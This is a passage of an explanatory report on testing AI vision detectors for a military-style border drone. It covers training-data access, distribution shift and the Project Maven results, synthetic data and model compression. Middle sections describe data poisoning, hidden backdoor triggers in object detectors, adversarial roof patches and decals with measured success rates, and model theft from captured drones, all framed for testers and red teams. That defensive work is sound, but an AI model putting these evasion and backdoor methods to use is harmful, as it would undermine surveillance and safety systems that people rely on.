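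Reports differ on how open the scheme is. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that gives allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. The ministry's account and Asters' summary contradict this. The figure also matches one from OCHI, a separate non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that it had collected 2 million hours. Ritters may have combined the two collections.

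Much of the footage belongs to the Ukrainian state. Since 2 July 2026, the defence ministry and other security bodies have been able to license state-owned intellectual property under a new procedure, with at least 25 percent of the fees going to the authors or inventors, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine licensing of state owned defense IP* (2026). UNN's *For military personnel developing technologies for the front, a reward system* confirms that the rules cover the Defence Forces' video and images. Prospective licensees may be able to examine the material under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the border force's testers could inspect a sample before anyone pays. Ownership of clips that crews have sent to OCHI is less clear.

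A second official scheme, Brave1 Dataroom, would be less useful to the border force. Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, built it with the American company Palantir, initially to help detect and intercept aerial threats such as Shahed attack drones, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) reported that only Ukrainian industry could use it in January 2026. Russia's defence ministry has also given drone developers access to a large video dataset, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

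### Whether combat footage suits a border

Kant told DefenseScoop that the Ukrainian footage includes every weather condition and every terrain type. But most of the fighting has been on plains and in towns, so a buyer with a mountainous border should ask how many frames show each type of terrain.

The people in the footage also behave differently. UNITED24 Media describes soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid an attacking drone, whereas someone crossing the border 3 km from the camera may not know the drone is there. Myronenko says the ministry prioritizes data with direct operational relevance in combat. That is sensible for Ukraine's army, but it probably leaves out many of the sheep, shepherds and empty slopes that cause a border guard's false alarms. Some clips may also show an operator's crosshair on the target, so a detector could learn to look for the crosshair.

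Ukraine's defence ministry reports that the AI trained on the Avengers data detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. To interpret that figure, a tester would need to know how the ministry counted the targets the AI missed. If it counted only those that people later found in the video, the true detection rate is probably lower.

Developers disagree about how far more data can make up for such problems. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its system was effective because of a lot of data and consistent, high-quality training. Walrus said the real shortage was of properly labelled and cleaned data. Another million frames of tanks on a plain would do little to help the border force's detector find a person on a snowfield.

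### How much testers need to see

The Department of Defense guidebook says testers should get enough access to the divided datasets and, in some cases, to all the training data. They may also need to know exactly what the training program rewarded.

A vendor can reply that the data are its property. This argument has some force, because the labelled images may be worth more than the model. Walrus described labelling, cleaning and training as the most expensive and time-consuming part of development, and data quality as far more important than the quality of the model. If the images reached a competitor through a government office, the vendor could lose its main advantage. A company that trained its detector in Avengers Labs couldn't hand over the images, because it never had a copy.

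Complete secrecy is still hard to defend, because someone has to compare the independent test set with the training data to find out whether they overlap. If the company did this, it would see the test images, which would defeat their purpose, so either the testers or a third party trusted by both sides would need access to the training images. For simpler questions, such as how many frames show snow, testers could send a program to the company's server and receive only the counts, much as developers send their code to the Ukrainian platform.

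In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Freeman and Wach (2023) treat access to a system's model and training data as something the government can buy. They hypothesise that testers need fewer trials if they have the model, fewer again if they also have the training algorithm and data, and fewer still with engineering models of the whole system. A programme should then weigh the price of those rights against the cost of the tests they would save.

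To explore the idea, the researchers set up two stand-ins for a mission to detect attackers from a drone. The widely used detector YOLO sorted football players into allies and enemies by their shirts in one, and vehicles by size in the other. The researchers also proposed using Bayesian statistics, which update an initial belief as results arrive, to combine evidence from successive stages of testing. They describe the work as building blocks for a later study of costs and benefits, so the savings are still a hypothesis.

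Showing 90 percent recall takes 29 clean crossings. If a review of the training data justified as much confidence as 10 clean crossings, the testers would need only 19 more. Nobody has established how many crossings such a review can replace, and too high a number would let a poor detector pass. A review could also reveal a reason for more testing, such as the missing snow here. Access to the training data may therefore be more useful for deciding where to fly than for reducing the number of flights.

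### Models with an undisclosed past

Even a reviewer with full access to the company's 60,000 frames might see only the data from the last stage of the detector's training. Developers often start with a pretrained model, which someone else trained on a very large general collection of images, and then adjust it with a smaller set of their own. This saves time and often gives better results, because much of what the model learned about edges and shapes still applies. But if the original developer keeps its collection secret, the data card describes only the images used for the adjustment.

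Freeman and Wach had a similar problem with the YOLO detector. They did not know how it had been tested before they acquired it, so they concluded that they could not judge how well that testing matched the real mission and would have to test the detector further.

The border force's testers can't find out whether a public set of test images was in the secret collection, so they should give little weight to a high score on it. They can also test the detector on images they film themselves after the model's release, which can't have been in the collection. If the detector does much worse on these than on similar public images, it may have memorised the public ones, or the new images may be harder.

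Testers can also have the company fine-tune two different pretrained models on the same 60,000 frames and compare their mistakes. If both models miss people lying down, testers can check the company's own images first for the cause. If only one does, the cause is more likely that model's earlier training or its design. If the detectors for the day and thermal cameras came from the same pretrained model, they may miss the same people.

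None of these tests will reveal everything in the original collection, and they could easily miss a deliberately hidden fault. The testers should at least record the pretrained model's name, version, release date and hash. If the company later builds an update on a different pretrained model, the hash will no longer match, and the force will know that its earlier test results may not apply.

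## Tampering with data and deceiving the sensor

An adversary can plant a hidden fault in a pretrained model, though such faults can also be accidental. An adversary without access to the model can try to deceive the camera instead. Data poisoning is tampering with training or test data to make a model misbehave. A hidden trigger is an object or pattern that makes a tampered model fail, although the model works normally without it. Evasion changes what the sensor records, through camouflage, decoys or printed patterns, so that even an untampered model makes a mistake. Theft is copying the model or the data behind it.

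| Threat | What the adversary needs | What a test can reveal | What a test can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning of training data | A way to change images or labels, through a labeller, a supplier or a public dataset | Altered files, odd images, low recall for one kind of target | Ordinary-looking images with a few wrong labels |
| Hidden trigger in a supplied model | Influence over the training, or a chance to swap the finished file | A swapped file, or a trigger that testers happen to try | Any trigger that nobody tries |
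| Evasion at the sensor | Control over what the camera sees; knowledge of the model helps | How often a given disguise works in given conditions | Disguises that testers haven't thought of |
| Theft of the model or its data | A captured drone, a way into the company's network, or repeated access to the model's output | Whether a test team can make a copy, and how long it takes | Whether someone already has one |

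The threats overlap, because poisoning is one way to plant a trigger and a stolen model makes evasion easier. Test data need protection too. If someone removed every picture of a person lying down from the independent test set, a detector that can't find such people could still pass.

### Why accuracy tests miss a hidden trigger

An ordinary test will often expose crude poisoning. If someone deleted the boxes around a quarter of the people in the training images, recall would probably fall and the testers would look for the cause. A hidden trigger can leave recall unchanged, so the same test may miss it.

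Suppose the invented drone's detector has learned to ignore anyone carrying a bag with a certain emblem. It works as well as an untampered detector on all other images, because the training images without the emblem were labeled correctly. The testers run it on new images of 8,000 people, and it finds 90 percent of them. If one person in 100,000 carries the emblem, there is only an 8 percent chance that the images include such a person. If they do, that person would be one miss among about 800 that have ordinary causes.

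A larger test set would not help much. Estimates of recall are reliable only if the people in the test resemble the people who will cross the border, and smugglers who know about the emblem can carry it every time.

Researchers have planted triggers in many object detectors. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the triggers include T-shirts, exercise balls and digital patterns, and they can make real objects vanish or false ones appear. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) reports attacks that cut mAP50 by 70.0 and 84.5 percent in different settings. The targets included the common detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv7.

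Triggers made on a computer often work poorly as physical objects. *BadDet+* (2026) cites Doan and colleagues, who found this weakness in earlier attacks, such as those on traffic signs, and developed a more effective method. If a digital trigger fails in a test, that is therefore weak evidence that a physical one would fail too.

### Printed patterns seen from above

Evasion is easier to study because testers can put a disguise in front of the camera and count the misses. Much of the research uses adversarial patches, printed patterns that a computer has optimised to lower a model's scores.

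Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars, first by pasting patterns into the images digitally. The detector's mean average precision fell from 56 percent without a pattern to 6 percent with an optimised pattern on each roof. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 percent, so simply covering part of the roof accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost.

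The paper credits its physical-world figures to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The figures come from tests on three real cars, with a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof or long printed strips on the ground around them. A camera on a building filmed some of the cars from about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed others from about 60 metres.

Each result is the detector's average score for a car with the pattern, as a percentage of its average score without it. In the views from the building, roof patterns reduced scores to between 20 and 34 percent. The strips reduced them to 43 and 75 percent, although in the digital tests strips had lowered scores more than roof patterns did. In the drone's views, the roof patterns reduced scores to 21, 51 and 75 percent.

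A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would be missed at 30 percent of its usual score but still detected at 75 percent. The evidence is also limited, since 7,351 frames at 25 frames a second make up less than five minutes of video.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their decal patterns to colours that their printer could reproduce. In simulated aerial images, they compared each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Across four detectors, the optimised decals hid between 2.9 and 6.8 percent of the vehicles that each detector had found without them. Between half and nine-tenths of that effect came from the presence of any decal, regardless of its pattern. A programme that tests patterns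 should therefore repeat every trial with a plain sheet of the same size.

The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph with the decal and one without. In 21 pairs, the vehicle's apparent height was within the range used in the simulation, and the detector found the vehicle every time despite the decal. By the same arithmetic as for a clean run of border crossings, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, which is below that limit, so the researchers could not tell from the photographs whether the attack carries over to physical objects. They estimate that they would need about 100 usable pairs to find out.

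### How far the results carry over to a patrol

The border drone would be a harder target than the simulated one in some respects. Shrestha and colleagues also attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. In near-vertical views, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29 percent in views from almost directly overhead to zero at more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

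The border drone's camera can zoom, so distance alone does not protect it. At full zoom, each pixel covers about 5 cm at 3 km, close to the 5.6 cm the researchers assumed in designing their decals. A decal 2 metres wide would span about 37 pixels, compared with 7 when the operator zooms out to a 10-degree field of view. The viewing angle gives more protection, since a flat roof seen from 60 degrees off vertical looks only half as long as it does from above. But the researchers optimised their decals for overhead views, and a pattern on the side of a truck might work better at that angle.

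Changes in light had a smaller effect. The attack on the segmentation model succeeded 11 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the time of day. In the older street footage, roof patterns reduced one car's score to 25 percent of normal in sun and 26 percent in shade, but only to 34 percent when the car was moving. That camera stood on a building, so the footage doesn't show how an aircraft's vibration would affect the results.

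Video compression removes fine detail and would probably weaken some patterns, but it also makes the vehicles harder to detect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of compression. The border force's testers would have to film the patterns through the drone's normal radio link and score alerts as well as bounding boxes, since the tracker may keep following a vehicle that the detector misses for a few frames.

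Both experiments used vehicles. Their success rates should not be applied to people on foot, because a person who appears 9 pixels wide in the image leaves much less room for a pattern.

### What an attacker gains from a stolen model

Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for each of two related segmentation models, then tested both decals on both models. With the effect of an ordinary decal subtracted, the attack on the first model succeeded 15.2 percent of the time with its own decal and 6.0 percent with the other model's. For the second model, the figures were 5.6 and 3.2 percent. These results come from one run per model, but they suggest that keeping a model secret gives some protection but doesn't make an attack impossible.

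A drone that crashes across the border may carry a complete copy of the detector. Testers can have a specialist team try to copy the model from a recovered aircraft, to see whether its encryption prevents this. They should also check whether an attacker could use model inversion, which means working back from a model's outputs to details of its training data. For a military detector, those details could include the places and equipment in the images.

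Secrecy must also allow for testing, even though each copy of the model or its training data given to testers is another that someone could steal. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's datasets, trained parameters and training settings.

### Defences from signed files to red teams

The main official advice on protecting the data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its first defence is records that are hard to forge, including file hashes and digital signatures. The signatures also show who approved a file. The owner should sign the original dataset, anyone who changes it should sign the new version, and training should stop if the database fails its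 certificate check.

These measures work well against swapped files. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who takes over a lapsed address can replace the image. By the guidance's estimate, an attacker could often control enough of such a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the curator recorded a hash for each image, a buyer can detect the replacement and discard it. The border force's company films its own images, but whoever built its pretrained model may have used such a list. A signature also doesn't protect against an employee who alters images before signing them.

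Supplier checks are meant to cover tampering that happened before the files arrived. The NSA recommends a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier that had never looked for tampering could sign this in good faith, so the force should ask what the supplier checked and how.

Attacks through suppliers deserve serious attention. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a Pentagon briefing on cyber tests, uses an invented system for emergency vehicles as an example. It gives attacks through two equipment vendors the top feasibility score of 5, because test agencies have already carried out successful attacks through suppliers. A disabled USB port filled with epoxy scores 1. The example concerns equipment and software updates, but a new version of a detector could reach the drone by the same route.

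Screening for outliers is a way to find tampering inside the data. Suppose someone has altered 20 of the company's 20,000 original frames, and a screening program flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers then have about 218 frames to inspect, which is manageable, but two altered frames remain in the training set. The real result could be much worse, because subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers, as NSA warns.

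Wrong labels are even harder to detect. The company's spot check found that 4 percent of people were unlabelled. With one person per frame, that means 800 missing boxes, and 20 deliberate omissions would look the same as the accidental ones. Testers can check whether the missing boxes cluster around one labeller or one type of clothing. They should also review flagged images before deleting them, because the only pictures of people lying down may also be flagged as outliers.

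A trigger search uses software to check the finished model for a small pattern that makes detections vanish or appear when added to many different images. Finding such a pattern does not prove tampering, because Woo and Lee found patterns that defeated a detector nobody had tampered with. The search can also miss a trigger in a model that has been tampered with. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* shows that the trigger used in an attack can differ from the one used in training, so finding one does not guarantee finding the other.

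A search for a trigger can also fail because the search method is faulty. One of Shrestha and colleagues' attacks succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time, which made the model look almost immune. After they fixed a fault in their optimisation, the rate rose to 5.9 percent. Before trusting a negative result, testers should therefore plant a trigger in a copy of the detector and confirm that their search can find it.

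The manual also mentions differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems. A second detector from an unrelated supplier probably won't have the same trigger, so testers can inspect the images in which only one of the two finds a person. This works only if the trigger appears in the test images.

A red team imitates an adversary, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. It can combine methods that other tests treat separately, such as copying the model from a captured drone and using the copy to design a disguise. It can also alter some images in a copy of the training set and measure how many of the altered images the company's screening catches.

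The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is paying for a red team of this kind. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme called SABER, with repeated exercises in realistic settings. The test aircraft has colour and thermal cameras, and the red team has to consider both, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This is sensible because a printed pattern that defeats a day camera may barely show on a thermal one. The organisers also plan to vary how much the team knows about the system, which should help show how much protection secrecy provides.

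In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Such tests are needed because, according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and the risks there remain "largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that the attacks are difficult, or that few people have tried them under realistic conditions.

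DoD Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire tests to include "interrogation" and "extraction" as well as poisoning and evasion. It does not specify how many attacks to try or how many the system must withstand. Its glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, not as stealing a model, so a programme that followed the definition literally could leave out model theft.

The NSA suggests treating gradual changes in a drone's performance after it enters service as probably natural and abrupt ones as possible attacks. This is a weak guide on a mountain border, where the first snowfall can change performance abruptly. It also can't detect a hidden trigger before someone uses it, because the trigger doesn't affect performance until then.

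### Whether cheap decoys matter more

Most smugglers don't need to poison a dataset. Clothing that matches the ground costs little and requires no knowledge of the detector, and a few heated dummies could distract the guard.

The experiments support part of this objection. Random patterns and ordinary decals produced much of the effect that readers might credit to optimisation. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, an ordinary cargo marking defeated one segmentation model about a third of the time. Venkat and Anjali's drones rarely picked out a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes that nobody had designed to defeat AI. But none of these experiments used dummies, so they are better evidence for cheap concealment than for decoys.

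A rough calculation also supports the objection. If plain camouflage hides 3 of the 10 people who cross each night, the detector misses about 1,100 people a year. If there is a 1 percent chance that the detector contains a hidden trigger, and all 3,650 people who cross in a year would use it, the expected number missed because of the trigger is about 37 a year. The chance of a trigger would have to reach 30 percent for the two numbers to be equal. These inputs are guesses, but the gap is large enough that considerable errors in them would not change the conclusion.

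Average performance matters less to an army that relies on the same detector in hundreds of drones to warn of an attack, because one tampered update could make every drone miss the same vehicles on the same morning, without producing an alert for anyone to check. Camouflage, by contrast, has to work separately at each place, and a guard who zooms in may recognise a dummy.

The border force should therefore spend most of its adversarial test flights on camouflage and decoys. Its testers could dress some walkers to match the ground, set out dummies, and count how many of the guard's 30 nightly checks the dummies use up. Hashes and signatures take little enough effort to use anyway. A full red-team attack on the training data is easier to justify for a model that many units share.

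## Why performance falls between training and live use

A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test the model and the data it processes in live use.

A detector might find 95 percent of vehicles in clear desert but only 30 percent in snow. If 80 percent of the vehicles in the test set are in desert and the rest are in snow, its overall recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.82. If 80 percent of the vehicles on the mission are in snow and the rest are in desert, overall recall falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.43, even though the model and its recall in each condition are the same.

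Another detector might find 82 percent of vehicles in both places. It would also score 0.82 on the test set, but it would find nearly twice as many vehicles as the first detector on the snowy mission. A buyer who saw only the overall scores could not tell the two apart.

### What can change between the test and the mission

The desert example is a shift in the images, because the same vehicles look different in snow. A new camera can have a similar effect. Testers who have measured recall in snow can calculate the new average as above. If the test set contained no snow, they need images collected in snow before they can do that calculation.

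Performance can also fall because the mix of targets changes, even if each target looks the same as before. Suppose the example drone finds 95 percent of vehicles and 75 percent of people on foot. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it finds 85 percent of all targets. If a new checkpoint closes the road and nine out of ten crossings are on foot, it finds 77 percent. This shift is the easiest to handle, because testers who scored vehicles and people separately can predict the drop without another flight.

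A change in what a label means is harder to deal with. Say an army trains a detector to sort trucks into "farm" and "military", and the enemy then starts moving troops in farm trucks. The same picture of a farm truck may now need the label "military". Training on more images with the old labels would reinforce the error, so people have to relabel the images. If the troops are under a tarpaulin, the picture may not show which trucks carry them. The border drone is less affected because it reports only "vehicle" and leaves the guard to judge who is inside.

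One event can cause several shifts. The first snow whitens the ground, sends the shepherds and their sheep down the valley, and puts people in thicker clothing. If the drone's results got worse that week, testers would need trials that vary these conditions separately to find out why.

### Measured losses in aerial images

Detectors are much less accurate on aerial images than on ground-level photographs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that the detector Cascade R-CNN does 50 percent worse on VisDrone, a standard collection of drone images, than on two standard collections of ground-level photographs. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, does 30 percent worse on a collection of aerial images in which people appear very small. The survey attributes the losses to changes in the images caused by altitude and camera characteristics. Some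 of the loss probably occurs simply because a person who covers only a few pixels is hard to find, even for a detector trained on thousands of such people.

Height and viewing angle also affect accuracy within aerial images. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared detectors on images from 30, 60 and 100 metres up, with the camera tilted either 30 degrees below the horizontal or straight down. Accuracy generally fell with height, especially when the boxes had to fit closely. Every detector did better looking straight down, probably because objects hide each other less from that angle. The invented drone views its walker at 30 degrees below the horizontal, so scores from overhead images would probably overstate its accuracy.

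Recognising a particular person is harder than detecting one, and a small change in height can make it much less accurate. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports on software that matches people in drone images to images from the ground. Its first choice was right 36.0 percent of the time from 10 metres up and 15.9 percent from 15 metres. Those figures don't measure detection, but they matter to a border force that wants to use a patrol's camera to confirm that the patrol has found the person the drone saw.

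Performance can also fall when the thermal camera changes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports this for the same kind of detector, although its targets were drones, not people. The detector scored 0.690 when its training and test images came from the same collection, and 0.459 when they came from different camera systems. Detectors trained on grey thermal images scored below 0.095 on a collection that appears to show temperature in false colours. The researchers could not separate the effect of the colours from that of differences in viewing geometry and scenery. Even so, the border force should record which display setting the training images used, and make sure that switching a guard's screen to colour doesn't also change the detector's input.

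Bad weather can cause false alarms as well as missed detections. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes how dense fog blurs objects seen from high up until a detector confuses them with background structures.

*Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, 2023) introduced a collection of drone images from the Nordic region and stated that nobody had yet studied vehicle detection in snow with real drone images. *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (2024) reports that the collection has 8,450 labelled frames with 26,313 cars, filmed over northern Sweden from 120 to 250 metres up. It includes falling snow under cloud, patchy snow in poor light and fresh snow in bright sun. A tester who listed "snow" as a single condition would combine all of these.

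Developers could show such differences by publishing separate scores for different conditions. *Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images* (2025) divides one standard test set into nine groups by light and fog, altitude and viewpoint, and scores each group separately. Separate scores for desert and snow would have distinguished the two detectors that both scored 0.82 overall.

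### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven is the best-known military case of distribution shift. Accounts of its early accuracy differ, even for the places where the team first used it. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true, since a detector can find most real objects and still produce more false detections than correct ones. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses.

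According to the same review, models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, and that accuracy there was 30 percent or lower.

In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage. This was partly a labelling problem, because whether a wrecked tank should be labelled "tank" can depend on whether the task is to find vehicles or to count the tanks that can still fight.

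In the most widely quoted figures, which come from Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and only 30 percent in snow (cited in York, 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the 84 and 60 percent figures and adds that the training data came mostly from deserts.

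These accounts agree on the size of the fall, but they are not independent, because most of them draw on reporting by Manson, who works for Bloomberg. None of them gives the number of test images or explains whether "accuracy" means recall, precision or something else. The Ukrainian results also come at least partly from satellite images, so they are only a rough guide to performance on drone video.

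The models improved with new data. Manson told The Wire China that the team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain their models, after which scores began to recover. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson speaks of retraining models overnight, though the full recovery took longer. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a strip of border 50 km long and 1 km wide would have 500 incorrect detections.

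A weak detector can still be useful if people check its results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports an Army test in which AI alone had a precision of 44 percent and analysts alone about 85 percent. When the AI pointed analysts to places to check, their precision exceeded 95 percent and they finished in about an hour instead of more than five. However, precision doesn't measure missed targets, so the test doesn't show whether a detector that stops finding things in snow would still be useful.

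There is little public evidence of how well Maven's models work today. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over much of the computer-vision work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but gives no figures, conditions or test design. Air Force Times reports an overall accuracy of roughly 60 percent, citing the Defense Department's own data. That figure matches the older one from Bloomberg and may repeat it.

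Manson's account of a newer effort suggests that more data has not been enough. Since 2023 the military has gathered an enormous number of images of Chinese ships, and its software can sometimes recognise a destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. According to Bateman's interview, attempts to put automatic target recognition on attack drones had not succeeded, partly because the models were difficult to install on many different aircraft.

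Official checks on the models have become more systematic. In September 2024, NGA (2024) announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models by judging how programmes develop and test them. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day accreditation process open to companies. Such accreditation could show a border force that a vendor's test methods were sound, but the force would still have to ask for the model's recall in snow.

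### A missile from an unfamiliar angle

An experimental US Air Force program failed in a similar way and also overestimated its own accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson described the experiment in late 2021, as reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. The testers then switched to a second sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

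The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the account doesn't show which change lowered performance. The detectors in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* did best with overhead views, so these views are not difficult in themselves. But a model can still fail on them if its training data didn't include any.

Simpson considered the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. In this experiment, a border guard could not have told from the detector's scores that conditions were unfamiliar, and raising the threshold would probably have removed few of the errors. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for detection. Suitable data are hard to get because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese missile from every angle.

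### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

A developer with no winter footage can use synthetic data, meaning simulated or generated images. For example, the developer can build a snowy pass in a 3D simulator, add people in any pose, and choose the light and camera angle. The simulator records which pixels belong to each person, so the labels are exact and take little work, even for people so faint that a human labeller would miss them. Military developers particularly need synthetic data because, as *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains, their real datasets are often small and sensitive.

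Other methods start from existing images. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can produce new pictures of a chosen type of vehicle. The method in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) turns colour images into infrared ones to prepare a detector for places where nobody has filmed in infrared.

Synthetic images tend to help when developers add them to real images, but the results tend to be disappointing when they replace real images entirely. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison by Geng and colleagues, who trained some image classifiers on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion and others on real pictures from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The classifiers trained on real pictures did consistently better. This is plausible, because a generator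 can recombine its training images but has no other information about what the world looks like. If its training data included few thermal images of people in snow, the ones it generates may look convincing and still have the wrong contrast.

Simulated scenes can also use the wrong camera angles. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) inserted simulated drones into real thermal images from HIT-UAV, the collection that Venkat and Anjali examined, and trained a detector on the result. The detector did best when the simulated camera angles matched those of the real images. Random angles across the whole aerial range worked nearly as well, but a fixed eye-level view did not represent aerial views properly. A developer who doesn't know exactly how the border drone will fly should therefore vary the angles widely.

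Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by training the same detector twice, once on synthetic images and once on real ones, then scoring both versions on the same real footage. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) lists mixing real images into the training set and finishing the training on real images as two common ways to narrow the gap. Both require the border force to have some real footage of the winter pass, and it needs additional footage held back for the test.

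*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) used real and synthetic drone images to test four systems that look for road debris. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but they ranked in the same order. A buyer could therefore have used the synthetic test to choose the best system, but not to predict how well it would do. Four systems is a small sample, though, and a random ranking would match the real one 1 time in 24.

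The same researchers compared real and synthetic images for five other uses of drones. The synthetic sets differed from the real ones in their mix of objects and in how densely the objects were packed, and they contained too few small targets. The shortage of small targets would matter most on the border. If the simulator draws most people 60 pixels tall and real people appear 6 to 30 pixels tall, a high score on synthetic images is weak evidence of how well the AI will perform on the mission. Testers can check for this mismatch in an afternoon by plotting the heights of the bounding boxes in both sets.

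### Losses from shrinking the model

Even with suitable training data, a detector can lose accuracy when developers compress it to fit the drone's small computer. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) covers the main compression methods. Quantization stores the model's numbers with less precision. Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.

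*A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) gives results for an aerial detector before and after compression.

| Version | Average precision | Small objects | Large objects | Frames per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28.3% | 41.3% | 63.0% | 26 |
| Pruned | 26.6% | 37.8% | 69.7% | 44 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 26.8% | 38.1% | 64.7% | 45 |

The final version lost only 1.5 points overall, but it lost 3.2 points on small objects while gaining 1.7 on large ones. That is a poor tradeoff for a drone that looks for people 3 km away, because they appear small in the image.

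The compression may not have been necessary for speed. The researchers also ran the original model through TensorRT, software that makes a model run more efficiently on a given chip. It then processed 47 frames per second with an average precision of 28.1 percent, making it more accurate and slightly faster than the pruned and distilled version. That speed would be enough for a camera that films at 25 frames per second. A force might still need the smaller model to save memory or battery power, but it should ask the developer to try running the original model through TensorRT first.

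There is also a limit to how much a developer can prune. *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (2026) tested three pruning thresholds. The most aggressive damaged some layers so badly that the model could no longer learn, while settings lower than the chosen one gave no size benefit. Pruning slightly reduced accuracy even after retraining, but distillation restored it to about its original level. In the YOLOv8 study, distillation recovered only 0.2 of the 1.7 points lost, so developers can't rely on it to restore accuracy.

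Small models can outperform larger ones. The lightweight network did better than YOLOv3, a general detector more than 20 times its size, especially on small or distant threats. It was a specialized model that classified small pieces of the image, and it worked alongside a motion detector. This design may work well for finding people who are walking, but probably less well for people standing still.

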